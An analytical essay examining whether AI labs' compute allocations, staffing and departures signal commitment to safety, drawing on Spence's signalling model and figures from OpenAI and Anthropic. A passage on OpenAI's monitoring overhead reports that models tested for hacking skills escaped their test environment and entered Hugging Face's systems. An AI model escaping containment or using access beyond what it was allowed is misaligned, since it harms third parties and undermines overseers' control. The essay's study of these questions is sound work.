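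The third row covers the objection that a rich lab may fund safety for show. The more a lab gains from looking responsible, the more it must spend on safety before anyone can infer that it is committed. The last row is relevant to the Superalignment team, which reportedly had between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute, mostly on the oldest chips. If the report is right, the allocation was no evidence of commitment, because an indifferent leader would readily have given that much. It is harder to say whether it was evidence of indifference, because a committed leader who expected little from more chips might also have given little.

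Spence also found that any value of *y\** between 1 and 2 works equally well as long as the employer believes in it, so there are infinitely many possible equilibria. Similarly, no particular share of compute naturally marks a lab as responsible. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI companies can show good intentions, makes the related point that a signal works only if the community receiving it gives it the meaning the sender intended. OpenAI's staff had a threshold of 20 per cent because OpenAI had given them that figure, and people still disagreed about which total the percentage referred to.

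### Other reasons to fund safety

Spence acknowledges in a footnote that people may want education for its own sake or for status, and says these returns should be added to the wage. Labs also have reasons to fund safety besides their leaders' concern for it, and each one makes a given safety budget weaker evidence of what the leaders value.

Recruitment is the best documented motive. Leike remarked that the pledge was an effective retention tool, and there are earlier examples. Altman told OpenAI's first recruits that it would remain a pure non-profit, according to the New Yorker passages in TheZvi, and programmers took significant pay cuts to join. Mowshowitz thinks the claim to be the good guys was perhaps the main selling point. Early on, executives also discussed a plan to get rival countries to bid for the company's technology, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.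 Hedley, who was involved, said Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. If Hedley is right, even an executive with no interest in safety would have had a good reason to keep safety-minded researchers happy.

Safety research can also improve the product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since their more powerful models also tend to follow users' intentions better. The more this is true, the less credit an executive can claim for funding the work, because a company that cared only about revenue would also pay for research that made its chatbot more reliable. Staff can learn more about what leaders value from computing power spent on problems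 with no customers yet, such as superintelligence alignment.

Mowshowitz goes further and says that OpenAI spends too little on alignment even on purely commercial grounds. If so, greed alone can't explain the spending, and its leaders would also have to be short-sighted or doubt that the research works.

Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, though he doesn't see nefarious schemes behind them. The public never sees an internal compute budget, so publicity is a poorer explanation for a generous budget than for these public acts, although staff retention is still a possible one. Spence points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and neither need executives who divide chips in a private meeting.

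### A promise and its delivery

A pledge and a delivered budget meet the test to very different degrees. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal in AI, largely by when the sender bears the cost. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. The sender bears sunk costs at the start, as when a company builds a testing facility, and installment costs later. Reducible costs also come at the start but can be recovered over time, as with an investment in more interpretable models.

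In its July 2023 pledge, OpenAI publicly committed itself to providing compute in installments. It gave up very little by publishing the pledge, and a company indifferent to safety could have made the same announcement. How much OpenAI stood to lose by breaking the pledge depended on whether anyone could tell, and it had published neither a schedule nor the total. CSET lists accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres as an example of an installment cost. With similar tools, staff could have tracked the deliveries, and OpenAI would have had much more to lose by breaking the pledge.

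Spence built his model for people who look for work too seldom to develop a reputation for honesty, so they rely on costly signals instead. A large lab hires constantly, so it can in principle ask people to trust its promises if it has usually kept them. Researchers who joined or stayed because of the pledge were relying on OpenAI's reputation, because OpenAI had not yet incurred a cost they could observe.

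Lab employees also have less chance to correct a mistake than the employer in Spence's model, who eventually finds out how good a graduate is and adjusts the next offer. They may wait years for a comparable test of their leaders, such as a decision about whether to delay a profitable model that failed its safety evaluation. Until then, they may see nothing that contradicts a wrong belief about what the budget meant, whether favourable or unfavourable.

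### What employees have said

The most direct testimony about resources comes from the Superalignment team. Leike complained that it struggled for compute, and the anonymous accounts described how little it received. A current member of OpenAI's alignment team, who posts under the name roon, gives nearly the opposite picture for 2026. He wrote that the team is one of the largest and "most compute rich" research programmes at OpenAI, and that when a specific team dissolves, it usually has more to do with people than with functions. Asked whether colleagues work on existential risks, he said they do so as much as the Superalignment team did, and mentioned research on detecting deceptive behaviour and on supervising models' written reasoning.

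Both accounts may be accurate, because they are about two years apart. But roon gave a rank, and a programme can be among the best supplied with chips in a company and still have a small share if the company divides its research among many programmes. Mowshowitz replied that the work is good and worth doing but mostly concerns existing and near-future models. He disagrees with roon about whether that research should count as superalignment, not about how many chips the team has.

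If roon's account is right, critics who judge OpenAI by how it allocates compute should conclude that it takes alignment more seriously than its spokespeople make it sound. When the New Yorker's reporters pressed Altman about safety, he told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a company representative seemed not to know what existential safety meant.

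Most of the other statements by employees are about racing, release decisions or culture, and they are easy to mistake for evidence about resources. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, led transparency work on its safety team and had written in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework for catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. He objected to continual sprinting towards launches, which he thought left no room for the necessary caution. He also told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's culture was broken. These objections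 were about pace and culture, so a larger compute budget might not have changed his mind.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on how to train models there and at OpenAI. According to Nolan, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well and were locked in a race to get there first. His account of Anthropic is a problem for the view that allocation shows values. If leaders who fear catastrophe use most of their chips to build more capable models because they expect a less careful rival to build them otherwise, their budget is evidence of their beliefs about rivals as well as their values.

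Two current Anthropic employees backed parts of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that concern rises with seniority, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both describe a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Neither blames a shortage of chips in the quoted remarks, and more compute might or might not help.

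In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. It is the broadest expression of employee opinion in this record, but it again concerns pace rather than priorities. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, found researchers who spoke more directly about priorities, saying that the leading companies are too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind.

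Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and researchers fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Several employees also said that executives have become out of touch with how severe the risks are. These fears are about whether leaders will accept a loss for the sake of safety, which a compute budget is also supposed to show. But the employees are thinking of a cancelled release, or in some cases an end to training new models, which would cost far more than any plausible safety budget.

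There is less evidence about the other large labs. The former Google researchers who described a shortage of chips meant any work outside the main training run, and Musk addressed his warning about wasted GPUs to engineers in general. Neither statement was specifically about safety, so outsiders cannot infer from them whether safety researchers at Google or xAI feel worse treated than their colleagues. Meta employees signed the July letter, but they did not need an opinion about Meta's safety budget to sign it.

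Surveys could avoid some of these problems if they asked employees what they think of their own employer's compute allocation. The 2022 AI Impacts survey that Nolan cites instead asked machine learning researchers about the future of AI. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, but someone who believes that could still be content with how their employer divides its chips.

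### Who speaks, and who stays quiet

Lab employees who complain in public are an unrepresentative sample, as critics of the complaints often point out, and the sample is biased in more than one direction.

People who resign are on average less happy with their employer than people who stay, so resignation statements give a worse picture of a lab than its staff as a whole would. Safety researchers, like other researchers, also want more chips for their own projects. Reporters add to the effect because they are less likely to write about a team that got its budget on time.

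Financial incentives mostly discourage public complaints, because employees and former employees who hold shares lose money if the company's reputation suffers. OpenAI's exit agreements strengthened that incentive while the Superalignment team was short of compute, so staff probably had more complaints in those months than they made public, and the public ones may be harsher than average.

After Robinson's essay, some online commenters demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold, 爱范儿 reports. Others joked that people find their moral compass once they no longer need to work. Spence's argument supports these doubts about sincerity, because resigning is a smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich and so is weaker evidence that they mean what they say. But a person with nothing left to gain from the company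 also has less reason to flatter it, and their wealth has no bearing on whether a team got its chips. A more likely source of distortion is that the public hears mostly from early, wealthy employees and seldom from junior ones.

Anonymity lets current staff speak, which partly corrects for the excess of former employees among the sources. It also removes the penalty for exaggeration, and readers can't tell how many of Mills's sources work on safety or have ever seen a budget. Named employees who defend their company, as roon did under a well-known pseudonym, have an incentive to make it look good, so their accounts are probably too favourable. Hubinger and Marks said alarming things under their own names, which would normally make them very credible. But Amodei had also called for slowing down, so they risked less than someone at a company whose leaders deny there is a problem.

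Confidentiality keeps figures out of the public record, whether they would reflect well or badly on a company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's former chief futurist, objected that OpenAI had not said what kind of information. Whether or not the accusation was fair, an employee who knows the safety teams' exact share of compute now has a strong reason to keep it private.

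Political donations are a useful check because the donors still work at OpenAI and give their own money. Greg Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who supported the right of states to regulate AI safety. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. So some current employees disagree with the leadership too, not just people who have left. However, large donors are richer and more political than their colleagues, and their donations expressed a view on regulation rather than on how the company allocates compute.

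Leike does not fit the picture of an embittered leaver very well. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his parting message, in which he told OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them and believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. He was trying to influence the people who remained, which may have given him a motive to dramatize, but he would have lost their trust by making an easily disproved claim about compute.

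These biases matter most for general claims. For example, they make the public record close to useless for estimating how many employees think safety is short of resources. They matter less for a specific figure such as the Superalignment team's reported share, which is too far below 20 per cent for resentment to be a good explanation. The passages that TheZvi quotes include no denial of that share from OpenAI.

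## The view that a small compute share says little about commitment

Some people accept that safety teams get a small share of compute but doubt that it is evidence of what leaders value. They argue that safety research needs fewer chips than training a frontier model, so a leader who cared equally about both would still give safety much less. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, and a count of safety compute can easily leave it out. Every team at a lab is short of chips, and executives may refuse a safety team's request because nobody powerful argued for it. If these arguments are right, 6 per cent could be generous at one lab and 20 per cent wasteful at another, depending on what their researchers could do with the chips.

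### Anthropic's 6 per cent

The best figure for testing this view comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It proposed that labs track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates compute, and it included a snapshot of each from inside Anthropic. The measurements were meant to help with a coordinated slowdown, which Dario Amodei had called for a few days earlier. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic tracks compute because it is the main fuel for AI and its allocation shows where developers put their effort. The company added that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", which could make it useful in a coordinated slowdown. Compute allocation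 could still be a poor guide to how seriously a company takes safety, even if it is easy to verify.

In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The research and development total excludes the chips that serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27 to 38 per cent of the company's compute spending. If research and development used nearly all the rest, safety research had roughly 4 per cent of the company's total compute.

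According to IT之家, Anthropic calls the 6 per cent a conservative estimate because it excludes research that improves both safety and capabilities. It also excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers, models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly measure the company's overall effort on safety.

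One week is also too short to show a trend, because the share depends on what everyone else at the company is doing. Suppose that safety research uses 6 of every 100 chip-hours in the research budget and a large training run uses 30. When the run ends, the company temporarily lends those chips to customers. Safety's share rises from 6 per cent to 8.6 per cent, although the safety researchers have no more compute than before. A run that started in the week of the count would lower the share. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs agree to slow down.

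Press reports disagree about a second figure, 12 per cent, that Anthropic published for the same week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research and development compute that went to AI-driven research, meaning research that AI agents carry out, whether or not it concerns safety. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of research compute in general. The first reading fits EconoTimes' report that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, since a company considering such a limit would want to know the current share. The second reading is supported by IT之家's much fuller account of Anthropic's method. Both outlets agree on the 6 per cent, but their reports are not enough to justify quoting the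 12 per cent as a safety figure.

A small share of a very large total can still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s by the end of 2025. Four per cent of a million is 40,000. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, and a fifth of those would have been 20,000. On these rough numbers, Anthropic's safety researchers had about twice as much compute in July 2026 as OpenAI would have set aside if it had given a fifth of its chips to safety at the end of 2023. This somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because the models that safety researchers study have also grown, and the same experiment takes more compute on a current model. Still, a researcher who moved from a lab that gives safety a high percentage of its compute to one that gives it a low percentage could end up with more chips.

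### Where safety research ends

Anthropic's published figure excludes mixed-purpose work, such as research on getting models to follow instructions reliably. There may be a lot of this work, so excluding it could change the result a great deal. If it took 10 per cent of the research budget, a company could accurately report either 6 per cent or 16 per cent for safety, depending on whether it counted that work. The 10 per cent is hypothetical, because Anthropic's figure doesn't show how large this category is.

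The same difficulty arises for people who want to limit capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition can identify exactly which work speeds up AI. They recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, since a limit is worthless if companies can escape it by relabeling their work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both rules make sense for slowing AI down, but a safety team that does much of its work by reading transcripts and designing tests would barely register in such a count, however good the work was.

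A company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to count every doubtful project as safety. Anthropic chose a stricter rule and got a less flattering number, which makes the 6 per cent more believable as a minimum. The strict rule is also better for judging commitment, since a company that cared only about revenue would pay for mixed-purpose research anyway. It is too narrow, however, for measuring how much safety research gets done.

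Classifiers raise a different problem, because they can use as much compute as safety research does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its proposal for audited disclosures with an example lab that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 per cent for other research such as safety, and 4 per cent for classifiers. Safety's share of the lab's research compute is just under 6 per cent, close to Anthropic's figure. If the lab also counted classifiers as safety, it would report 8 per cent of its total compute. Either figure could be the right one to publish, but the compute used to screen customers' messages isn't available for safety researchers' experiments.

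There is less evidence for OpenAI. roon's remark in April 2026 that alignment is among the company's largest and most compute-rich research programmes is good evidence that it isn't among the lowest priorities for compute. But the remark doesn't show what share alignment gets, which could be as low as Anthropic's. If OpenAI divided its research compute among 50 programmes, the average share would be 2 per cent, and a programme with 6 per cent would have three times the average.

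His remark also depends on what counts as alignment. In the exchange that TheZvi reproduces, he listed "confessions" (getting a model to admit misbehaviour) among the team's projects, and added that anyone who rejects the premise of such research would also have rejected the Superalignment team's work. If he is right, the dispute over whether OpenAI abandoned superalignment is partly about whether the original research was any good, and more compute for the same projects would not satisfy the critics.

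### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI gave another 20 per cent figure for safety, this time for something quite different from its pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company's new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 per cent to the compute cost of whatever it covered. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra cost. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

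Two events led to the changes. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

An overhead is a percentage of the work it is added to, so it can't be compared directly with a research share, which is a percentage of a whole budget. If a training job uses 100 chip-hours, a 20 per cent overhead brings it to 120, and monitoring accounts for 17 per cent of the total. The company-wide figure depends on how much of OpenAI's compute is monitored. If a tenth is, monitoring adds 2 chip-hours to every 100 the company already uses, or about 2 per cent of the new total. If half is, the figure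 is about 9 per cent. OpenAI's announcement, as Constantin describes it, does not give the proportion.

Monitoring compute also serves a different purpose. It may stop a model from breaking into another company's systems, but it doesn't show how to build a model that wouldn't try. The amount of monitoring scales with the amount of risky work, so OpenAI could double its monitoring compute by doubling its riskiest training. If, as OpenAI says, its 2023 pledge always covered safety work across the whole company, it could perhaps count monitoring towards the total. The 20 per cent overhead still wouldn't prove that it had met the pledge, because the two percentages have different denominators.

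Still, the overhead supports the view that a research share can mislead. Paying a fifth more for some of a company's most important work and stopping some of it for two weeks is expensive, but none of that cost would appear in the alignment team's budget. However, OpenAI acted after a serious breach, when even executives with little interest in long-term safety would have wanted better monitoring.

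### What a shortage of chips costs

How much a small share matters depends on what researchers could do with more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes a simple model of software progress from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. In it, progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the work of researchers, human or AI, and compute is what they have for experiments. The inputs are multiplied because each depends on the other. Researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli puts it, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running.

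If the Superalignment team expected 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute and received 1 per cent, the bottom of the reported range, it had a twentieth of the compute it expected. If it still had all the researchers it expected, its output would be 0.05^0.45, or about 26 per cent, of what it would have been with the full compute. That loss would be severe but smaller than the 95 per cent cut in compute, because the team would still have all its researchers.

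Greenblatt's exponents are for software progress in general, and safety research may depend less on compute. With exponents of 0.15 for compute and 0.85 for labour, the same team would still produce about 64 per cent of the expected output. In Gan's formula for safety research, half of what a lab learns requires no compute of its own, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute share. Gan applies the formula only to increases above a starting share of 5 per cent. If it also held for cuts, a team with a twentieth of its compute would produce 61 per cent of the expected output.

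| Compute received, as a fraction of what the team expected | Output with an exponent of 0.45 | Output with an exponent of 0.15 | Output with Gan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth | 26% | 64% | 61% |
| One-tenth | 35% | 71% | 66% |
| One-quarter | 54% | 81% | 75% |
| One-half | 73% | 90% | 85% |

If the first column of results is right, a leader who withholds 95 per cent of a team's compute eliminates most of its work. In the other two columns, the team loses between a third and two-fifths of its work, and a leader who cared about safety might conceivably accept that loss to free a lot of chips for something else. The exponent of 0.15 is an assumption, chosen to show how much the results depend on it, and Gan's formula is also an assumption.

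Under the same model, an even-handed leader who wanted the most research for a given budget would divide spending between chips and salaries in proportion to their exponents. With a compute exponent of 0.45 for capabilities research, that means spending 82 cents on chips for every dollar of salary (0.45 ÷ 0.55), and with an exponent of 0.15 for safety research, it means 18 cents. If researchers in both fields earn the same, each safety researcher would then get a little over a fifth as much compute as a capabilities researcher.

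This affects how to interpret Anthropic's figure. If safety research has an exponent of 0.15, a lab with 23 per cent of its researchers working on safety would give them about 6 per cent of the research compute, even if it tried equally hard to make safety researchers and other researchers productive. If safety research needs as much compute per researcher as other research, 6 per cent of the compute would be right for 6 per cent of the researchers. Judging commitment from the compute share therefore also requires knowing how many of the lab's researchers work on safety.

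The critics can fairly object that the formula assumes a team can use compute in any quantity. A team with a twentieth of the chips can run a twentieth as many small experiments, but it may be unable to run any that need a frontier model. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage at OpenAI had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, and those might have been worth more than everything the team could still do. A figure of 64 per cent for total output could therefore be correct and still leave out the most important results.

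A low return on compute doesn't by itself justify a low share, because the size of the danger matters too. In Gan's formula, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and nearly tripling it, to 14.8 per cent, speeds it up by 36 per cent. Gan considers a lab racing to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of it on the way. A regulator can take compute from customers to reduce that risk, up to a limit on how much service they lose. Spending this compute mostly early, when what researchers learn can protect against more of the later danger, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

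The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as consequences of such assumptions, not as predictions. They still show a gap in the argument that safety work doesn't need many chips. A leader who believed the danger was anywhere near that large would want more safety research even if each extra chip added little. The low return justifies a small share only if the leader also thinks the danger is modest, or that the chips would do more for safety elsewhere. The budget is then evidence about the leader, though it may reflect a belief about risk rather than a lack of concern.

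### Chips, people or ideas

Safety researchers' remarks leave it unclear whether compute, ideas or something else limits their work. Leike said his team sometimes struggled for compute and that this made the research harder. Hubinger's warning that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests a shortage of ideas, although researchers often get ideas from experiments, which need compute. roon describes a team that is well supplied with compute by OpenAI's standards and mentions no shortages.

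They may all be right, because they do different kinds of research. Leike and Sutskever planned to build an automated researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute, about as much as any safety research could need. Someone who studies the internal workings of a small model needs far less, and someone who writes the rules for how a model should behave may need hardly any. An exponent for safety research as a whole would average over all of these. It would also depend on the lab's choices, since a team that expects little compute will hire people and pick projects that don't need much. After a few years, executives could truthfully say that the team doesn't need much compute.

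Estimates vary widely even for AI research in general. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers' labour became about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the boost it was then seeing from its AI tools. Greenblatt doubts this because he thinks a fortyfold speed-up would much more than double progress. The more labour has to speed up to double progress, the more something else, such as compute, must be limiting it. Since informed estimates differ this much for research that labs do every day, we are unlikely to have an exact figure for safety research soon.

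Compute also matters more to safety teams as AI takes over more of the labour. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A safety team that was refused compute in 2023 lost experiments but kept all its researchers, whereas a team that relies on AI agents also loses some of its workforce, because the agents run on chips. The claim that safety work is mostly a matter of clever people thinking hard is therefore less plausible than it was.

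The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's overall research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give researchers more compute as they become more productive, and that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra compute is counted. The same reasoning applies to safety teams. In Greenblatt's model, a team whose labour quadruples gets about 2.1 times as much done if its compute stays the same, and four times as much if its compute quadruples too. In this example, a lab that gives its safety researchers AI agents but no extra chips for experiments misses about three-fifths of the possible gain.

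### Scarcity and bargaining power

Many requests for compute are refused because compute is scarce. According to a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, fungible pool" and can move them between research, training, paying customers and its own staff's use. The company has usually faced more demand for compute than it could meet. It buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before it needs the chips, so a manager who agrees in March that a safety project deserves more compute can't order chips for April and can only take them from someone else.

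But the same facts make a refusal more informative in one respect. If chips can move freely between uses, then when a safety team is told that none are available, somebody has usually decided that another use was worth more at that moment. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its infrastructure could prove poorly suited to its needs if those needs change, so the chips are not perfectly interchangeable, and a safety team may sometimes get old ones because nobody else can use them.

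Scarcity also doesn't easily explain very large shortfalls. Researchers at Ai2 ask for two to three times as many GPUs as the institute has. If a lab under the same pressure cut every request by the same proportion, each team would get between a third and a half of what it asked for. The Superalignment team reportedly got between a twentieth and a tenth of the 20 per cent it was promised. The comparison is loose, because a promise isn't a request and teams may inflate their requests. However, OpenAI knew that chips were scarce when it made the promise, and it based the amount on compute it had already secured.

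Bargaining power can explain more of the gap. Most of Kahn's sources thought the team's problems grew worse once Sutskever was no longer there to argue for it. As chief scientist and a board member, he could raise a refused request with the other executives as their equal, while Leike had to complain to one of the people who had been refusing the requests. A safety team is in a weak position anyway when it asks for chips between budgets. The team training the next model has a launch date and the product team has customers waiting, but research on systems that don't exist yet can nearly always wait another month, so even an executive who sincerely admired it might postpone it every time.

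Staff who then conclude that the executive despises their work would be wrong about the motive, but right to expect more refusals. That expectation may matter more to someone deciding whether to stay. If, as one source said, the team was short of compute from the start, the loss of Sutskever cannot fully explain the shortage.

Leaders can offset a safety team's weak bargaining power by giving it a senior advocate, or by reserving compute for it in advance so that it doesn't have to argue for compute every quarter. A public pledge of a fixed amount looks like such a reservation. If executives then made the team compete for flex compute anyway, they were partly responsible for its weak position. Weak bargaining power is a better excuse for a lab that never promised its safety researchers anything, where a team with a junior leader and no product might get little compute simply because nobody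 had thought to protect it.

Noam Shazeer's team at Google lost compute while he was still there, so even a famous advocate can't guarantee a team's compute. Comparing teams that lost a powerful sponsor would still help. If capabilities teams at OpenAI had also lost most of their flex compute whenever a senior leader left, the Superalignment team's experience would look like ordinary office politics. If they had kept it, employees would have had much better reason to think that safety was the difference. The executives who handled the requests could make that comparison from their own records, but most of the researchers they refused could not.

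## Staff numbers, model access and testing time

Six per cent of a lab's research compute could be plenty for a dozen safety researchers and very little for several hundred, so the number of people sharing it matters. Staff numbers, access to unreleased models and the time allowed for testing them are also evidence of how much a lab's leaders care about safety. If a safety team is short of compute because the lab's leaders care little about safety, it should probably be short of people and time too. OpenAI is the only lab with much of a public record on these measures. Its record on testing time resembles its record on compute, at least until 2026, but its safety staff can look large or tiny depending on who counts.

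### How many people work on safety

In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. That is 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. She did not disclose her method or define a safety role, so the count may include policy staff and people who deal with abusive users as well as alignment researchers.

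Mentat gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If Olson's total includes those numbers, that leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. She left out Meta, which seems to have no public count from 2025 or 2026.

The Verge Today also put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, in its report on Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026. That figure uses a broad definition that covers all the teams Kolter listed in court. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* used a much narrower definition, counting technical safety staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). It listed 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 in the whole field. Such counts rely on what labs publish and can miss people who work on safety only part of the time.

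The shares also depend on the denominator. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a polemical blog post, put total staff in March 2026 at about 4,500 for OpenAI and 1,500 for Anthropic. OpenAI's research organization had about 500 people in late 2025, its chief research officer told Core Memory. The table uses these totals.

| Lab | Safety staff | Date | Basis of the count | Share |
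|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 | May 2026 | Court testimony; all safety teams | 4.4% of all staff |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2025 | Survey of the field; technical safety work only | 3% of research staff |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 2025 | Survey of the field; technical safety work only | Unknown |
| Anthropic | At most about 170 | March 2026 | What remains of Olson's total; no definition | At most 11% of all staff |
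| xAI | 2 or 3 | March 2026 | Press reports; no definition | Unknown |
| Meta | No recent count | | | |

OpenAI's two figures differ by a factor of 13, and hiring between 2025 and May 2026 can plausibly explain only a small part of that difference. Many of the 200 people probably work on the safety of current products, and some may work outside the research organization. If all of them belonged to it, they would make up a remarkable 40 per cent of its staff. OpenAI was planning to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, and would need about 355 safety staff by then to keep their share of the company constant.

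The count of safety researchers would help most for Anthropic, which has published a compute share to compare it with. If safety research depends only weakly on compute, an even-handed lab might give 6 per cent of its research compute to 23 per cent of its researchers. If 500 of Anthropic's 1,500 employees were researchers, 115 of them would have to work on safety, which is well within the limit of 170. But the public figures also allow for only 30, which would give safety 6 per cent of the researchers as well as 6 per cent of the research compute.

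### Departures since 2024

The best-known estimate of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he said that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated and described people "individually giving up" as the company shifted towards products.

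Losing 14 people out of 30 is far more than ordinary turnover. At an annual turnover of 15 per cent, a group that size would lose about three people in eight months. Kokotajlo left four months before he gave the estimate, so part of it was presumably second-hand. However, Goldman named eight of the people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike, so a very large error is unlikely. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record but did not give its own count.

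According to *OpenAI exodus*, Kokotajlo gave up shares that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his count was accurate.

Some of the people who left OpenAI continued the same work elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work. Others stayed at OpenAI but changed teams, and Kokotajlo said some of them could still work on similar projects. His figure therefore measures how many specialists OpenAI kept. That is a fair test of whether they thought OpenAI was a good place to do the work, but the field lost fewer specialists than OpenAI did.

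Nobody seems to have repeated his count. The 15 technical staff listed for 2025 are close to his 16, but his group probably included governance staff like him, and the two lists may not overlap much. It would also be wrong to conclude from his 16 and the 200 of 2026 that safety staffing had grown twelvefold. OpenAI has hired some safety staff since his count, including Dylan Scandinaro, recruited from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team.

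OpenAI has had trouble keeping its heads of safety. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* records that Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left in November 2024. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving by July 2026, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. But the whole company was losing senior people. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who left in the first eight months of 2026, including the chief revenue officer and a former finance chief, so the departure of a head of safety isn't necessarily a sign of trouble with safety.

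Other labs have lost safety leaders too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week that February. One was Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, who wrote that staff faced "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". His letter is a serious complaint about the company's values, but it doesn't show how large his team was or whether Anthropic replaced him.

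### The teams that OpenAI closed

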